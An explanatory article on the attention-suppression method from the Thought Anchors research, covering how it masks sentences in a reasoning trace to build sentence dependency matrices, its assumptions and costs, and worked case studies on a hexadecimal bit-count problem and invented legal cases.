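# Paul C. Bogdan's attention-suppression method and sentence dependency graphs

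## Reasoning traces and the search for the sentences that matter

Attention suppression is a technique for finding which sentences in a language model's written reasoning depend on which earlier sentences. A researcher takes a finished piece of reasoning, blocks the model from attending to one sentence, and measures how far the model's predictions for each later sentence shift. Repeating this for every sentence gives a map of dependencies. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues proposed the technique in *Thought Anchors* (2025) as one of three ways to find the steps that steer a model's reasoning.

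Bogdan's method analyzes the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. A reasoning model is a large language model trained to work through a problem in writing first. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 were early examples. Bogdan (2025), in *Paul Bogdan's Shortform*, reports that on hard questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, a reasoning version of Llama-3.3-70B writes about ten times as many sentences as the ordinary version does when asked to think step by step. Reasoning models write at some length even when asked "2 + 2 = ?", which he attributes to their training.

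Safety researchers already read these traces for signs of misbehaviour. But a trace can leave out things that influenced the answer, and a long one contains a lot of routine arithmetic. In *Thought Anchors*, the forum post they adapted from the paper, Bogdan and Macar add that a reader who judges importance by eye will often miss the sentences the outcome depended on.

### How a model writes a trace

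A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, the network runs once over all the text so far. Researchers call this single run a forward pass. It ends in a list of scores, one for every token in the model's vocabulary, and these scores are the logits. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

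Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens more strongly. For example, if there were only two tokens, with logits of 2 and 1, the first would have a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 84% at 0.6, the value that Bogdan and colleagues used. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Repeating this several thousand times produces a trace.

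Within a forward pass, information moves from earlier tokens to later ones only through attention, which is why it is meaningful to block attention to a sentence. The network is a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads. For the token at the current position, a head assigns weights that sum to 1 across that token and every token before it. The head then takes a weighted average of the information at those positions and passes it to the current one, so a head that places 0.9 of its weight on one early token draws mostly on that token. Heads differ in which tokens they weight most heavily. The model in the main experiments has 48 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,920 heads in all.

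To compare the model's predictions with and without such a block, one needs a number for how far apart two probability distributions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Suppose that after the words "the answer is" a model gives "20" a probability of 0.8 and "19" a probability of 0.2, and that some change to the input makes both probabilities 0.5. The divergence of the first distribution from the second is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. With P and Q swapped it is about 0.22, so the order matters. The divergence is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit. It measures only the size of a change, so it would still be about 0.19 if the model had started with 0.8 for "19" and 0.2 for "20".

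### Why the sentence is the unit

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what neural networks compute internally, has mostly studied single forward passes. A typical study traces how the activations (the numbers inside the network) change from layer to layer. This works well when the answer is the next token, but much less well for a reasoning trace, because each forward pass takes in text that earlier passes produced. A complete explanation of the pass that outputs "19" at the end of a trace might show that the model copied the number from the line above, but it would not explain why, two thousand tokens earlier, the model began the calculation that produced it.

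Sampling adds another difficulty. The network is deterministic, but each token is drawn at random, so any one trace is only one of many the model could have written. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) list this among several obstacles in *Thought Branches*, a follow-up to the original paper. Another is that each drawn token is a discrete choice, so gradients, which measure how a small change in one part of a network alters the output, cannot pass through it. They propose treating the written steps of a chain of thought as a reasoning model's intermediate states, much as activations are the intermediate states of a forward pass, and finding how those steps connect.

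Finding the important parts of a reasoning trace requires dividing it into steps, which could be tokens, sentences or paragraphs. Bogdan and colleagues argue that sentences are more coherent than tokens and often match the reasoning steps a language model identifies when asked to divide a trace, while a paragraph is more likely to combine several steps. Models write in tokens, and earlier work by Eric Bigelow and colleagues looked for forks in a text token by token, but most tokens mean little alone. One sentence often puts forward a single proposition, and Bogdan and Macar estimate that a trace has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens.

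Working with sentences instead of tokens shrinks the problem by more than that ratio when studying the links between steps. A trace of 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, about the average in the study, has some 10,300 pairs of sentences and almost nine million pairs of tokens. A person can look over a table of 10,300 sentence pairs and see a pattern in it. Sentences can also be sorted by function, which would be hard to do with tokens such as "the".

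The sentence may still not be the right unit. When a reader questioned the choice, Bogdan called it an assumption built into the analysis. He had some informal support for it, since tokens in the same sentence tended to receive more similar attention from later text than tokens in different sentences. Some sentences would fit badly, such as one in which the model proposes a plan and carries out half of it. The 2026 slides for Macar and colleagues still list the unit of analysis among the difficulties, with a question mark. The sentence is a reasonable place to start, and its main merit so far is practical.

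### Thought anchors and three ways to find them

Bogdan and colleagues call a sentence a thought anchor if it has outsized influence on the rest of the trace or on the final answer. The idea assumes that some sentences have more influence than others, and some evidence supported this before 2025. Several groups had found that many sentences in a chain of thought can be removed or reworded with little loss of accuracy.

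Such findings could also suggest that much of the trace is for show. Tamera Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that cutting a chain of thought short often doesn't change the model's answer. Bogdan argues that the missing part can still be useful. A model may reach a tentative answer and then confirm it, and the confirmation is useful if it changes the answer in, for instance, 1 to 10% of similar problems. This seems right, and it also explains why checking a single answer is a poor test of what a sentence does.

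A common earlier test was to interrupt the model after each sentence and force it to answer. A sentence counts as important if adding it changes the answers. Bogdan and colleagues ran this test and found that calculations scored highest. They object that it undervalues the sentences that led to the calculations. Suppose the model needs a certain late step to get the answer right, and reliably writes that step once it has settled on a plan. Forced answers will be wrong until that step, so the plan will appear to have had no effect.

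Their three methods each put a different question to the trace:

- Resampling: if the model had written something with a different meaning at this point and carried on from there, how would the final answers have changed?
- Receiver-head analysis: which earlier sentences draw a disproportionate share of attention from the text that follows, through the heads that concentrate on a few sentences?
- Attention suppression: which particular later sentences does the model predict differently when it cannot attend to this one?

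Whether a sentence counts as an anchor can therefore depend on the method, as the paper acknowledges. For example, a sentence might determine the final answer but have only a weak link to any one later sentence. According to the paper, all three methods tend to single out sentences that organise the work, such as plans and changes of approach, over sentences that carry it out.

The project came out of MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a twelve-week mentoring programme for new researchers in Berkeley, California. The fellows were Paul Bogdan, of Duke University, and Uzay Macar, of Aiphabet. They contributed equally, and a coin flip put Bogdan's name first. Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy are joint senior authors, and a coin flip decided their order too. According to the contributions statement, Nanda was the main supervisor, Conmy proposed the resampling method, and both first authors took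 part in the research, engineering and writing. The statement does not credit anyone in particular with devising attention suppression, so the method is best regarded as shared work, even if it sometimes goes under Bogdan's name.

Bogdan and colleagues posted the paper on 23 June 2025, replaced it two days later, and revised it again in August and October. The June abstract presented the three methods side by side. Their later abstract, which MATS displays on its site, leads with resampling and adds that the links between sentences can be used to predict how difficult a problem is and how far different kinds of question call for sequential reasoning.

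### The sentences and the traces

To compare sentences by function, Bogdan and colleagues sort them into eight categories, building on a scheme by Constantin Venhoff and colleagues. Five of these matter for the dependency maps. The examples of planning, uncertainty management and active computation below come from a real trace in the paper, in which the model works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The other two examples are illustrations from the paper about the area of a circle.

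| Category | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Proposes or decides on an approach | "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666₁₆ in decimal" |
| Uncertainty management | Expresses doubt, reconsiders or backtracks | "Maybe I messed up the decimal conversion." |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a formula or a detail without calculating | "The formula for the area of a circle is A = πr²." |
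| Active computation | Carries out algebra or arithmetic | "5 digits would be 5 × 4 = 20 bits" |
| Self-checking | Verifies an earlier step | "Let me verify: πr² = π × 5² = 25π." |

The remaining categories cover restating the problem, combining intermediate results and giving the final answer. The two largest categories, active computation (32.7% of sentences) and fact retrieval (20.1%), together make up more than half of a typical trace. Planning accounts for 15.5% and uncertainty management for 14.0%.

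OpenAI's GPT-4o assigned the labels in April and May 2025. The categories sometimes overlap ("let me verify" can open a check or a change of mind), and a different labeller would no doubt move some sentences. In response to the same prompt, GPT-4o also listed the earlier sentences whose results or ideas each sentence uses. These lists form a kind of dependency graph, but it depends on an outside model's interpretation of the text. Attention suppression instead looks for the dependencies in the model that processes the text.

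Attention suppression requires access to the model's internals, so researchers can't use it on models available only through a company's interface. The main experiments use DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model with about 14 billion parameters. DeepSeek made it by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on reasoning traces. The paper's appendix and Bogdan and Macar's post extend the work to other models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

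The problems come from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. Bogdan and colleagues ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems and chose ten difficult ones that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. This range is useful because hardly any sentence can be seen to affect the answer when the model always succeeds or always fails. For each problem they kept one trace that reached the correct answer and one that did not, 20 in total. The traces average 144.2 sentences (95% confidence interval 116.7 to 171.8) and 4,208 tokens (3,479 to 4,937), or roughly 29 tokens per sentence.

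The analysis excludes the end of each trace, after the point where the model gives the same answer in more than 98% of resampled continuations. After that point, the model is mostly confirming or writing up an answer it has already reached. The twenty traces contain nearly 3,000 sentences before the cutoff, a fair number for comparing categories. But they come from only ten problems, all in mathematics and all selected because the model's answers to them vary. A model may well organise its reasoning differently when a question is easy for it or involves no calculation.

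## How attention suppression measures the effect of one sentence on another

Attention suppression starts from a trace that the model has already finished. The researcher splits the trace into sentences and runs the question and trace through the model in one forward pass. This pass gives a prediction at every position, since each prediction depends only on the token at that position and the tokens before it. The baseline prediction at position t is a probability distribution Pₜ over the next token.

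The researcher then picks a sentence, i, and runs the same text again while blocking every later token from attending to it, in all layers and heads. A language model already uses a mask, a table of ones and zeros that sets which positions each token may attend to, and the block is a small edit to that table. *OBC-Prune* (2026), a technique for shrinking reasoning models that uses attention suppression to weight the sentences in a trace, describes the edit as changing a one to a zero wherever a token after sentence i would attend to a token inside it. The tokens of sentence i can still attend to one another and to the text before them.

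A head's weights still sum to 1. In a standard implementation, the software applies the mask before it normalises the weights, so the weight the head would have placed on the hidden sentence goes to the remaining visible tokens. If a head had placed 0.5 of its weight on sentence i, 0.3 on the question and 0.2 elsewhere, the last two would become 0.6 and 0.4.

In the second run, the software feeds the model the tokens of the original trace, whatever the model would have generated itself. This is known as teacher forcing. For example, without sentence i, the model might give "Alternatively" a higher probability than "So" at the start of a later sentence. The shift in probability counts towards the score, but the software still feeds in "So". Because both runs contain the same tokens in the same places, the researcher can compare them position by position. The calculation involves no random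 sampling, so repeating it on the same trace gives the same numbers, apart from rounding.

At each position after sentence i, the researcher computes the KL divergence between the two predictions, takes its logarithm, and averages the logarithms over each later sentence j:

E(i, j) = (1 / nⱼ) Σₜ ln D(Pₜ ‖ Pₜ⁽ⁱ⁾), for j > i

Here nⱼ is the number of tokens in sentence j, the sum runs over those tokens, and Pₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the prediction at position t with sentence i suppressed. The baseline is the first argument of the divergence, as it is in *OBC-Prune* and in Dalton's (2026) study of how models do addition, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*.

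Running the model once with sentence i suppressed measures that sentence's effect on every later sentence. Repeating the run for every i gives the entries of the suppression matrix. Only half of the matrix has entries, because the model predicts each sentence without access to later ones. Suppressing sentence 40, for example, cannot change a prediction in sentence 12. For the same reason, a dependency graph drawn from the matrix has no loops.

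The model predicts the first token after sentence i from the last token of sentence i, which can still attend to the whole sentence, so suppression never changes this prediction. *OBC-Prune* starts its sum one position later. Implementations must also handle divergences of exactly zero, whose logarithm is undefined, for instance by adding a tiny constant.

### A worked example

Suppose the model's vocabulary has only two words and sentence j has two tokens. The table gives each word's probability at each token, with and without attention to sentence i.

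| Position in sentence j | Baseline | Sentence i suppressed | KL divergence | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.368 | −1.00 |
| Second token | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.026 | −3.66 |

The first divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), and the second is calculated the same way. The mean of their logarithms is about −2.33, which is the matrix entry E(i, j). An entry is negative when the geometric mean of the divergences is below 1, and negative entries closer to zero indicate larger effects. Here the geometric mean is exp(−2.33), or 0.097, about half the ordinary average of 0.197.

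Averaging logarithms keeps one token from dominating a sentence's score. For example, nine tokens in a ten-token sentence might have a divergence of 0.001 and the tenth a divergence of 3, while all ten tokens in a second sentence have a divergence of 0.1. An ordinary average ranks the first sentence higher, at 0.30 against 0.10, because of that one token. The average logarithms are −6.1 and −2.3, so the second sentence ranks higher.

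This choice makes sense if a dependency ought to show up across a whole sentence, but it has drawbacks. The one token with a divergence of 3 might be the number that a calculation produces, and the only part of the sentence that depends on sentence i. Logarithms also magnify differences that hardly matter. If a token's divergence falls from 0.0001 to 0.00000001, the average for a ten-token sentence drops by 0.92, as much as if every token's divergence had fallen by 60%. Many tokens in a trace, such as the second half of a long word, are close to certain whatever came before, and their tiny divergences also affect the average.

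Later users of the method compute the effects differently. Dalton takes ordinary averages over tokens, and replaces sentences with smaller units because models often write in headings, bullet points and short phrases. Dalton scores each unit by its largest effect on any single later unit or on the answer, so a unit can score highly by strongly affecting one later step. *OBC-Prune* averages over all the tokens that follow a sentence and subtracts a correction, since earlier sentences have more text after them to influence. Bogdan and colleagues keep the whole matrix, which a dependency graph requires.

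### Direct and total effects

Resampling measures a sentence's total effect on a later one, both direct and indirect. Bogdan and colleagues designed attention suppression to isolate the direct effect, which they expected to map the logical connections in a reasoning trace more precisely.

A short trace might read "The radius is 5 cm. So the area is 25π. That is about 78.5 square centimetres." If the model had written 4 cm instead, it would then have written 16π and about 50.3. The first sentence therefore has a large total effect on the third, and resampling could detect it because the model rewrites everything after the change. Suppressing attention to the first sentence leaves "25π" in the trace. The model can get from 25π to 78.5 without attending to the radius, so the entry from the first sentence to the third should be small, while the entries from the first to the second and from the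 second to the third should be large. A graph of the large entries would be a chain of three sentences, much as a reader would describe the argument.

The effect is "direct" only in a limited sense, however. When the model reruns the text with the first sentence hidden, it also recomputes the activations at the second sentence without access to the first. In the original run, the activations at "25π" may have carried more than the wording, for instance that the figure came from a radius in centimetres. The model uses the altered activations when it processes the third sentence, so some of the measured effect can pass through the second. Suppression keeps the wording of the intermediate sentences constant, so an entry in the matrix covers all influence that doesn't travel through that wording.

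A stricter test would block only sentence j from attending to sentence i and let the sentences in between attend to it as usual. That would take a separate run for every pair, or about 10,300 runs for a trace of average length. It would also be narrower, since it would miss any effect that sentence i has on sentence j through the activations in between.

Mor Geva and colleagues had already blocked attention for a similar purpose in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). Their technique, attention knockout, cuts selected attention links to find the ones a model needs to recall a fact. They warned that when a researcher cuts the link between two positions at one layer, the information may already have crossed at an earlier layer. Attention suppression avoids this problem by cutting the links at every layer and for every later token. The contents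 of sentence i can then reach the later text only through the words the model generated while it could still attend to the sentence.

When a model restates a fact, later sentences can still draw on the restatement after the original sentence is hidden. In *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a five-day student project, JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz had models reason about invented criminal cases and hid sentences of the indictment one at a time. Hiding a sentence most strongly affected the sentences that restated its fact. They concluded that finding out how the model used a fact in its inferences would probably require hiding the restatements too, which they didn't have time to try.

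A small entry is weak evidence that a later sentence didn't need the information. If a trace states a formula in sentence 3 and again in sentence 10, hiding either one may barely change the calculation in sentence 20. Both will then look unimportant, even though the calculation needs the formula. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a later sentence can have several causes, each sufficient on its own.

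### Cost and access

For a trace of M sentences, attention suppression takes M + 1 forward passes over the text. With the study's averages of 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, that comes to 145 passes and about 610,000 tokens. In resampling, Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations from each sentence, or 14,400 for a trace of this length. If the average continuation is half as long as the trace, the model generates about 30 million tokens. Generation is also slower per token, because the model must produce each continuation one token at a time but can process thousands of tokens of existing text in parallel. Attention suppression therefore reduces computing time by an estimated factor of roughly 50 or more.

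Computation can be reduced further by reusing the model's earlier results for the text before the hidden sentence, which is the same in both runs. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, explored a way to save more, which alters attention in just one layer and passes the result through a small network that approximates the rest of the model. After one full pass over the trace, each further sentence needs only a partial pass.

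Unlike resampling, however, attention suppression doesn't work on every model that will continue a given text, and its results describe a single trace. Wei and colleagues call such analysis local because it explains the steps a user sees, and they distinguish it from resampling, which describes the range of traces a model might have written. A local analysis can identify which earlier sentences shaped the model's predictions for a step, but it can't show how often the model would have taken that step.

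### Deleting the sentence instead

The October 2025 revision of the paper mentions a variant that deletes sentence i from the text instead of masking it. The researcher runs the model on the shortened text and compares its predictions for the remaining sentences with the baseline. JeaniceK and colleagues chose deletion because it is easier to program and requires no changes inside the model. They noted that it differs from masking only in the positions of the later tokens.

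Masking a sentence is almost equivalent to removing it, but there are two differences. Removing a 29-token sentence moves every later token 29 positions earlier. Qwen and Llama models encode position as the distance between tokens, so removal shortens only the distances between tokens before the sentence and tokens after it, while masking preserves all distances. Removal also makes the model predict the first token after the sentence from the end of the preceding one, so that prediction can change too.

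Wei and colleagues also delete sentences in their method, AttriCoT. They measure how much the deletion raises or lowers the log probability of the tokens the model actually wrote, while attention suppression compares whole distributions. They then fit a linear model to these changes, which also lets them use runs with two sentences missing. To compare methods, they perturbed the traces and measured how well each method's scores matched the model's behaviour. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, AttriCoT did up to 15 to 30% better than attention suppression, depending on the model. The two methods differ both in how they hide a sentence and in what they measure afterwards, so this comparison can't show whether deletion is better than masking.

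### The two assumptions

Bogdan and colleagues say the method assumes that a model's logits accurately capture the meaning of a sentence, and that suppressing attention doesn't cause serious out-of-distribution behaviour (unrepresentative behaviour caused by input unlike anything in training). They tested these assumptions indirectly by checking that the matrix correlates with one from resampling, which doesn't depend on either assumption.

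The first assumption is doubtful. If hiding a sentence shifts the model's preference from "So" to "Therefore", the method registers a divergence even though the meaning is the same. The method can also understate a large effect. Suppose that sentence i is the reason the model stops to check its arithmetic. Hiding sentence i might make a check much less likely, which would sharply change the prediction for "Wait" at the start of the checking sentence. But once the software has fed in "Wait, let me check", the rest of the sentence is fairly predictable with or without sentence i. A large change in what the model would have done then shows up in only one or two tokens, and averaging the logarithms reduces its influence on the score.

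Shared wording can also produce a link. In one of the invented court cases, JeaniceK and colleagues found that sentence 3 strongly affected sentence 19. Both sentences contain the phrases "The prosecution says" and "the threshold". The researchers suspect the effect comes from induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a phrase by copying what followed it earlier in the text. If so, the model did use sentence 3 to predict sentence 19, but the link reveals little about the reasoning.

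An entry gives only the size of a change, so even when a link reflects reasoning, a large entry can mean that hiding the sentence made the model more confident in the word it already favoured. Dalton similarly notes that, for answers, a large score does not necessarily mean the model becomes less accurate without the hidden text. In that study, a checkpoint of Olmo 3 trained on preferences between answers was about as sensitive to statements about carrying digits as the final model, but its written reasoning did not produce a comparable gain in accuracy.

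Bogdan and colleagues list the second assumption among the paper's limitations, since suppression in effect makes the model process out-of-distribution information. The attention pattern itself is probably the lesser problem, because masking a sentence in every layer amounts, apart from positions, to reading a text that lacks it, and models handle incomplete texts all the time. It is stranger that the trace continues as if the sentence were there. Hiding "Hmm, let's see" leaves a coherent trace, but hiding the only statement of a formula leaves a calculation with no stated basis, which a model would rarely meet in its own writing. Any distortion is therefore likely to be worst for the sentences that the later text relies on most. It would exaggerate strong links more often than it created false ones, so the ranking of links is more reliable than their exact sizes.

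Comparing the results with those for randomly chosen text can help separate the two. Any disturbance from hiding text as such should appear whichever span the researcher hides. Dalton used matched random spans as controls and found that, in the final Olmo model, statements about carrying digits scored higher than the controls. This is evidence that the scores reflect what a span contains, at least for addition. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because later text is less likely to refer back to a random span, so hiding it disrupts the trace's coherence less.

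## What the dependency maps show about a reasoning trace

Bogdan and colleagues describe one dependency map in detail, for a trace in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it. The model is asked how many binary digits, or bits, the hexadecimal (base-16) number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the number in binary is 110 0110 0110 0110 0110. Four bits are enough to write any hexadecimal digit, so five digits seem to need 20 bits, but the first 6 is written as 110 instead of 0110 because a zero at the front of a number is dropped.

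### How the model gets from 20 to 19

The transcript numbers its sentences from 0. The model begins with the shortcut of five digits times four bits, and in sentence 11 it concludes that the number has 20 bits. In sentence 12 it decides to make sure, by converting the number or at least by looking for a leading zero. In sentence 13 it settles on converting to decimal, the most influential step in the trace according to resampling. It then multiplies each digit by its power of 16 and adds the results, reaching the total in sentence 32:

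393,216 + 24,576 + 1,536 + 96 + 6 = 419,430

A number N has floor(log₂ N) + 1 bits, where "floor" means rounding down. Since 419,430 is between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), its base-2 logarithm is between 18 and 19, so it has 19 bits, which the model calculates in sentence 41.

The model then writes that it had expected 20, notes "There's a discrepancy here", and suggests that it has made a mistake. It repeats the decimal calculation line by line, gets the same total, and goes through the powers of two again, but the answer is still 19. It returns to the conflict in sentences 64 and 65 and offers an explanation in sentence 66: "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted."

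The paper's account of the trace ends there, but the trace goes back and forth for several more sentences. Sentence 68 returns to 5 × 4 = 20, sentence 71 is a question about which answer is correct, and sentence 72 derives the leading zero a second time. Resampled continuations reach the right answer every time only when they start after sentence 73. Sentence 66 is therefore where the explanation first appears, and the paper makes the trace sound tidier than it was by calling that sentence the final resolution.

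### From the matrix to five arrows

The 74 sentences up to that point form 2,701 pairs, too many to draw as arrows, so Bogdan and colleagues plot the suppression matrix as a grid. Each column is a hidden sentence, each row is a later sentence, and darker cells mark larger effects. Column 12 shows how much hiding sentence 12 affected each later sentence, and row 66 shows how much sentence 66 depended on each earlier one.

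Keeping every entry above some cutoff, the simplest way to get a graph, works badly when sentences depend most on the text just before them, because short links crowd out the long ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that entries for adjacent sentences are around −1.5, the entry from sentence 12 to sentence 66 is −3.0, and the entries surrounding it are about −4.0. A cutoff of −2 loses the long link, while one of −3.5 keeps it along with nearly every adjacent pair.

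Each of the five links in the case study is a local maximum, an entry larger than those around it. In the invented example, the link from sentence 12 to sentence 66 would qualify because hiding sentence 12 affects sentence 66 more than hiding sentence 11 or 13 does, and more than it affects sentence 65 or 67.

| Link | Earlier sentence | Later sentence | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12→43 | "But wait, I should make sure that this is correct…" | "Now, according to this, it's 19 bits." | 31 |
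| 43→65 | "Now, according to this, it's 19 bits." | "So, why is there a difference?" | 22 |
| 12→66 | "…checking if there's any leading zero…" | "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted." | 54 |
| 32→46 | "419,424+6=419,430" | "Wait, let me check my calculations again." | 14 |
| 32→59 | "419,424+6=419,430" | "That seems correct." | 27 |

All five links span at least 14 sentences. They connect seven different sentences, and only sentence 32 is a calculation, even though 24 of the trace's 74 sentences are calculations.

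Local maxima are common, however. In a table of random numbers, an entry has a one-in-nine chance of exceeding all eight of its neighbours, which would give about 300 maxima among 2,701 entries. The real matrix is probably smoother, so it would have fewer maxima, but it is unlikely to have only five. The five arrows are therefore probably a selection, and they fit a sensible account of the trace. Without knowing how they rank among all the distant maxima, it is hard to tell how far the account came from the matrix and how far a reading of the trace guided the choice of arrows.

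### A tentative circuit

In mechanistic interpretability, a circuit is a group of network components, such as attention heads, that together carry out a recognisable task. Bogdan and colleagues extend the idea to sentences. They describe the first three links as a "tentative CoT circuit" (CoT means chain of thought) for self-correction, in which two conflicting conclusions lead the model to look for an explanation. The arrows run from the decision to check the first answer (12) to the result that contradicts it (43), then to the question of why the two differ (65). Another arrow runs directly from the decision to the explanation (66).

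The other two links form a smaller pattern inside this one. The model finishes a calculation (32), later decides to verify it (46), and confirms the result (59). The paper takes this as a further sign of circuitry.

"Tentative" is the right word because the evidence is one trace of one problem. The matrix gives the size of each effect, but descriptions such as "discrepancy" and "resolution" come from reading the sentences. The arrows also leave out part of the mechanism. The two conflicting conclusions, in sentences 11 (20 bits) and 41 (19 bits), have no arrows. Sentence 43 repeats the second conclusion, but sentence 12, which stands in for sentence 11, does not mention 20 bits.

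A circuit should let us predict what happens when part of it changes. If the conflict prompts the explanation, then editing sentence 42 so that the recalled value is 19 instead of 20 should make sentences 65 and 66 much less likely. Testing this would require letting the model continue from the edited text, which attention suppression does not do. The test would also have to be repeated on other traces where a model corrects itself.

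### Maps of legal reasoning

JeaniceK and colleagues made similar maps of reasoning about invented criminal cases, which involves very little calculation. They deleted sentences instead of masking them. The study was a final project in early 2026 for ARENA, a training programme in technical AI safety. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote 92 cases, each with a defendant, a charge and an indictment containing ambiguous evidence. The team instructed the model under study to assist a judge, and it reasoned about each case before giving a verdict of guilty or innocent. They sampled ten traces per case and concentrated on the 18 cases they classed as ambiguous, meaning that three to seven of the verdicts were innocent.

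The maps use R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Bogdan and colleagues had tried their other two methods on this model but not attention suppression, so the maps extend that method to a new model as well as a new subject.

They present case 21 most fully. Police found 47 grams of cocaine in Steven Brooks's apartment. The law in the case presumes that anyone with more than 28 grams intends to sell it. Brooks says he bought in bulk for a discount and uses 3 to 4 grams a day.

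Sentences depended most strongly on the one immediately before them, which produced a dark band along the diagonal of the map. JeaniceK and colleagues call this unsurprising. Neighbouring sentences share a topic, and the second often completes a thought begun in the first. In the hexadecimal trace, for example, sentence 41 begins "The floor of that would be 18". The word "that" refers to the previous sentence, without which sentence 41 would be hard to predict.

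Some links between distant sentences also stood out. The team suspects that the link from sentence 3 to sentence 19 comes from shared wording. Both sentences give the prosecution's point that the amount is above the legal threshold. The team suspects the same of several others.

They also used the matrix to extract what they call reasoning chains. If one sentence strongly affects a second, and the second strongly affects a third, the three form a chain. A minimum score removes weak links, and a penalty on adjacent pairs makes the chain less likely to simply follow the order of the text. In case 21, the chain consisted of sentences 3, 17, 18, 19, 24, 25 and 26. It starts with the legal threshold and moves to the main question, whether 47 grams and the paraphernalia indicate an intent to sell. It continues with Brooks's argument, the prosecution's argument and two sentences weighing the evidence,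 and ends with the model leaning towards innocent.

JeaniceK and colleagues find the chain fairly coherent, if repetitive. This is a modest success, because four of the chain's six links join adjacent sentences, which usually read coherently however they are chosen. A better test would be to see whether readers prefer this chain to a random one from the same trace with the same spacing. The chain also omits the link from sentence 3 to sentence 19, reaching 19 through 17 and 18 instead.

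The map for hidden sentences of the indictment also had a rough diagonal, because the model goes through the evidence early in its trace. The strongest links led to restatements, and even links that reached further into the trace appeared to lead to later restatements. The team suggests that the model echoes the evidence more than it transforms it, at least early on. The map also fits a model that copies out the facts first and then reasons from the copies, because the later steps would no longer need the indictment.

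### Shared wording and repeated facts in the hexadecimal trace

Shared wording and restatement could also cause problems in the original case study. The published transcript shows where this might happen, but the following discussion is an interpretation, not a result from the paper.

The wording objection applies most strongly to the link from sentence 12 to sentence 66. Sentence 12 mentions a "leading zero that might affect the bit count", sentence 66 contains "leading zeros are not counted", and "leading zero" appears nowhere in between. An attention head that continues phrases from earlier in the text could make "zeros" more likely after "leading", and hiding sentence 12 would remove that effect. A change at a single token can make a visible difference because sentence 66 has only about ten tokens. If the divergence at one of them rose a hundredfold, the average logarithm would rise by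 0.46.

But the model could also repeat a phrase because it had returned to its earlier idea. It raised the possibility of a leading zero, set it aside to do the conversion, and returned to it when there was a conflict to explain. The effects on individual tokens could help separate these explanations. If the link comes only from continuing a phrase, the effect should be concentrated on "zeros", after the software has fed in "leading". If the model is recalling the idea, there should also be an effect just after "because", before the model has committed to an explanation. Sentence 12 doesn't contain "because", so it offers no phrase to copy at that point. The two runs already provide the token-level data for this check, before the results are averaged by sentence.

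Simple copying seems less likely to explain the verification links. Sentence 32 ("419,424+6=419,430") and sentence 59 ("That seems correct") have no words in common, so it can't explain the link between them. But sentence 58 repeats the calculation in sentence 32 exactly, so hiding sentence 32 can affect sentence 59 indirectly by changing how the network processes the repeated line. The network might be comparing the two totals, as the arrow suggests, or it might only be responding to the repetition. The link from 32 to 46 is less ambiguous in this respect, because the model had not yet started to repeat the calculation.

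Restatement can cause the opposite error by hiding a dependency that exists. The model gives the figure of 20 bits in sentences 8, 11, 42 and 64, before the explanation in sentence 66. Hiding sentence 11 leaves the other three, including one only two sentences before the explanation. The entry from 11 to 66 could therefore easily be small, even though the explanation depends on the 20-bit conclusion, without which there would be nothing to explain. This may be why the conclusion in sentence 11 has no arrow.

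The same applies to the decimal total, which sentence 33 repeats immediately after sentence 32, so the matrix may understate how much the later check relies on the first calculation. Hiding every copy at once would fix this. The four copies of the 20-bit figure can be hidden in 15 combinations, and testing every combination for every repeated idea would take a lot of compute, but one extra run with all four hidden would give a reasonable first answer about that figure.

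### Difficulty and subject matter

A researcher can also compare maps across many problems, without interpreting individual arrows. Bogdan and colleagues rely on this kind of comparison when they claim, in their revised abstract, that the maps can help predict difficulty and distinguish sequential from diffuse reasoning. In sequential reasoning, each step depends mainly on one or two others, as in a long calculation, so a row of the matrix would have one or two dark cells. In diffuse reasoning, a step draws a little from many others, as when a judge weighs a dozen facts, so the row would have many paler cells spread across it.

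Wei and colleagues applied AttriCoT to five datasets and four reasoning models, and also found that the structure of reasoning differed notably between subjects and between models. AttriCoT measures something different from attention suppression, so such differences are less likely to be an artifact of one method.

Still, a dark diagonal by itself is poor evidence of sequential reasoning. JeaniceK and colleagues suspect that legal reasoning depends less on strict sequences of steps than mathematics does, and more on drawing together a broad set of facts, yet adjacent links dominated their maps too. Any connected prose is likely to have this band, so comparisons between subjects should exclude links between neighbouring sentences. Also, if harder problems produce longer traces, a measure based on links is useful for predicting difficulty only if it does better than counting sentences.

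### Tools for viewing the maps

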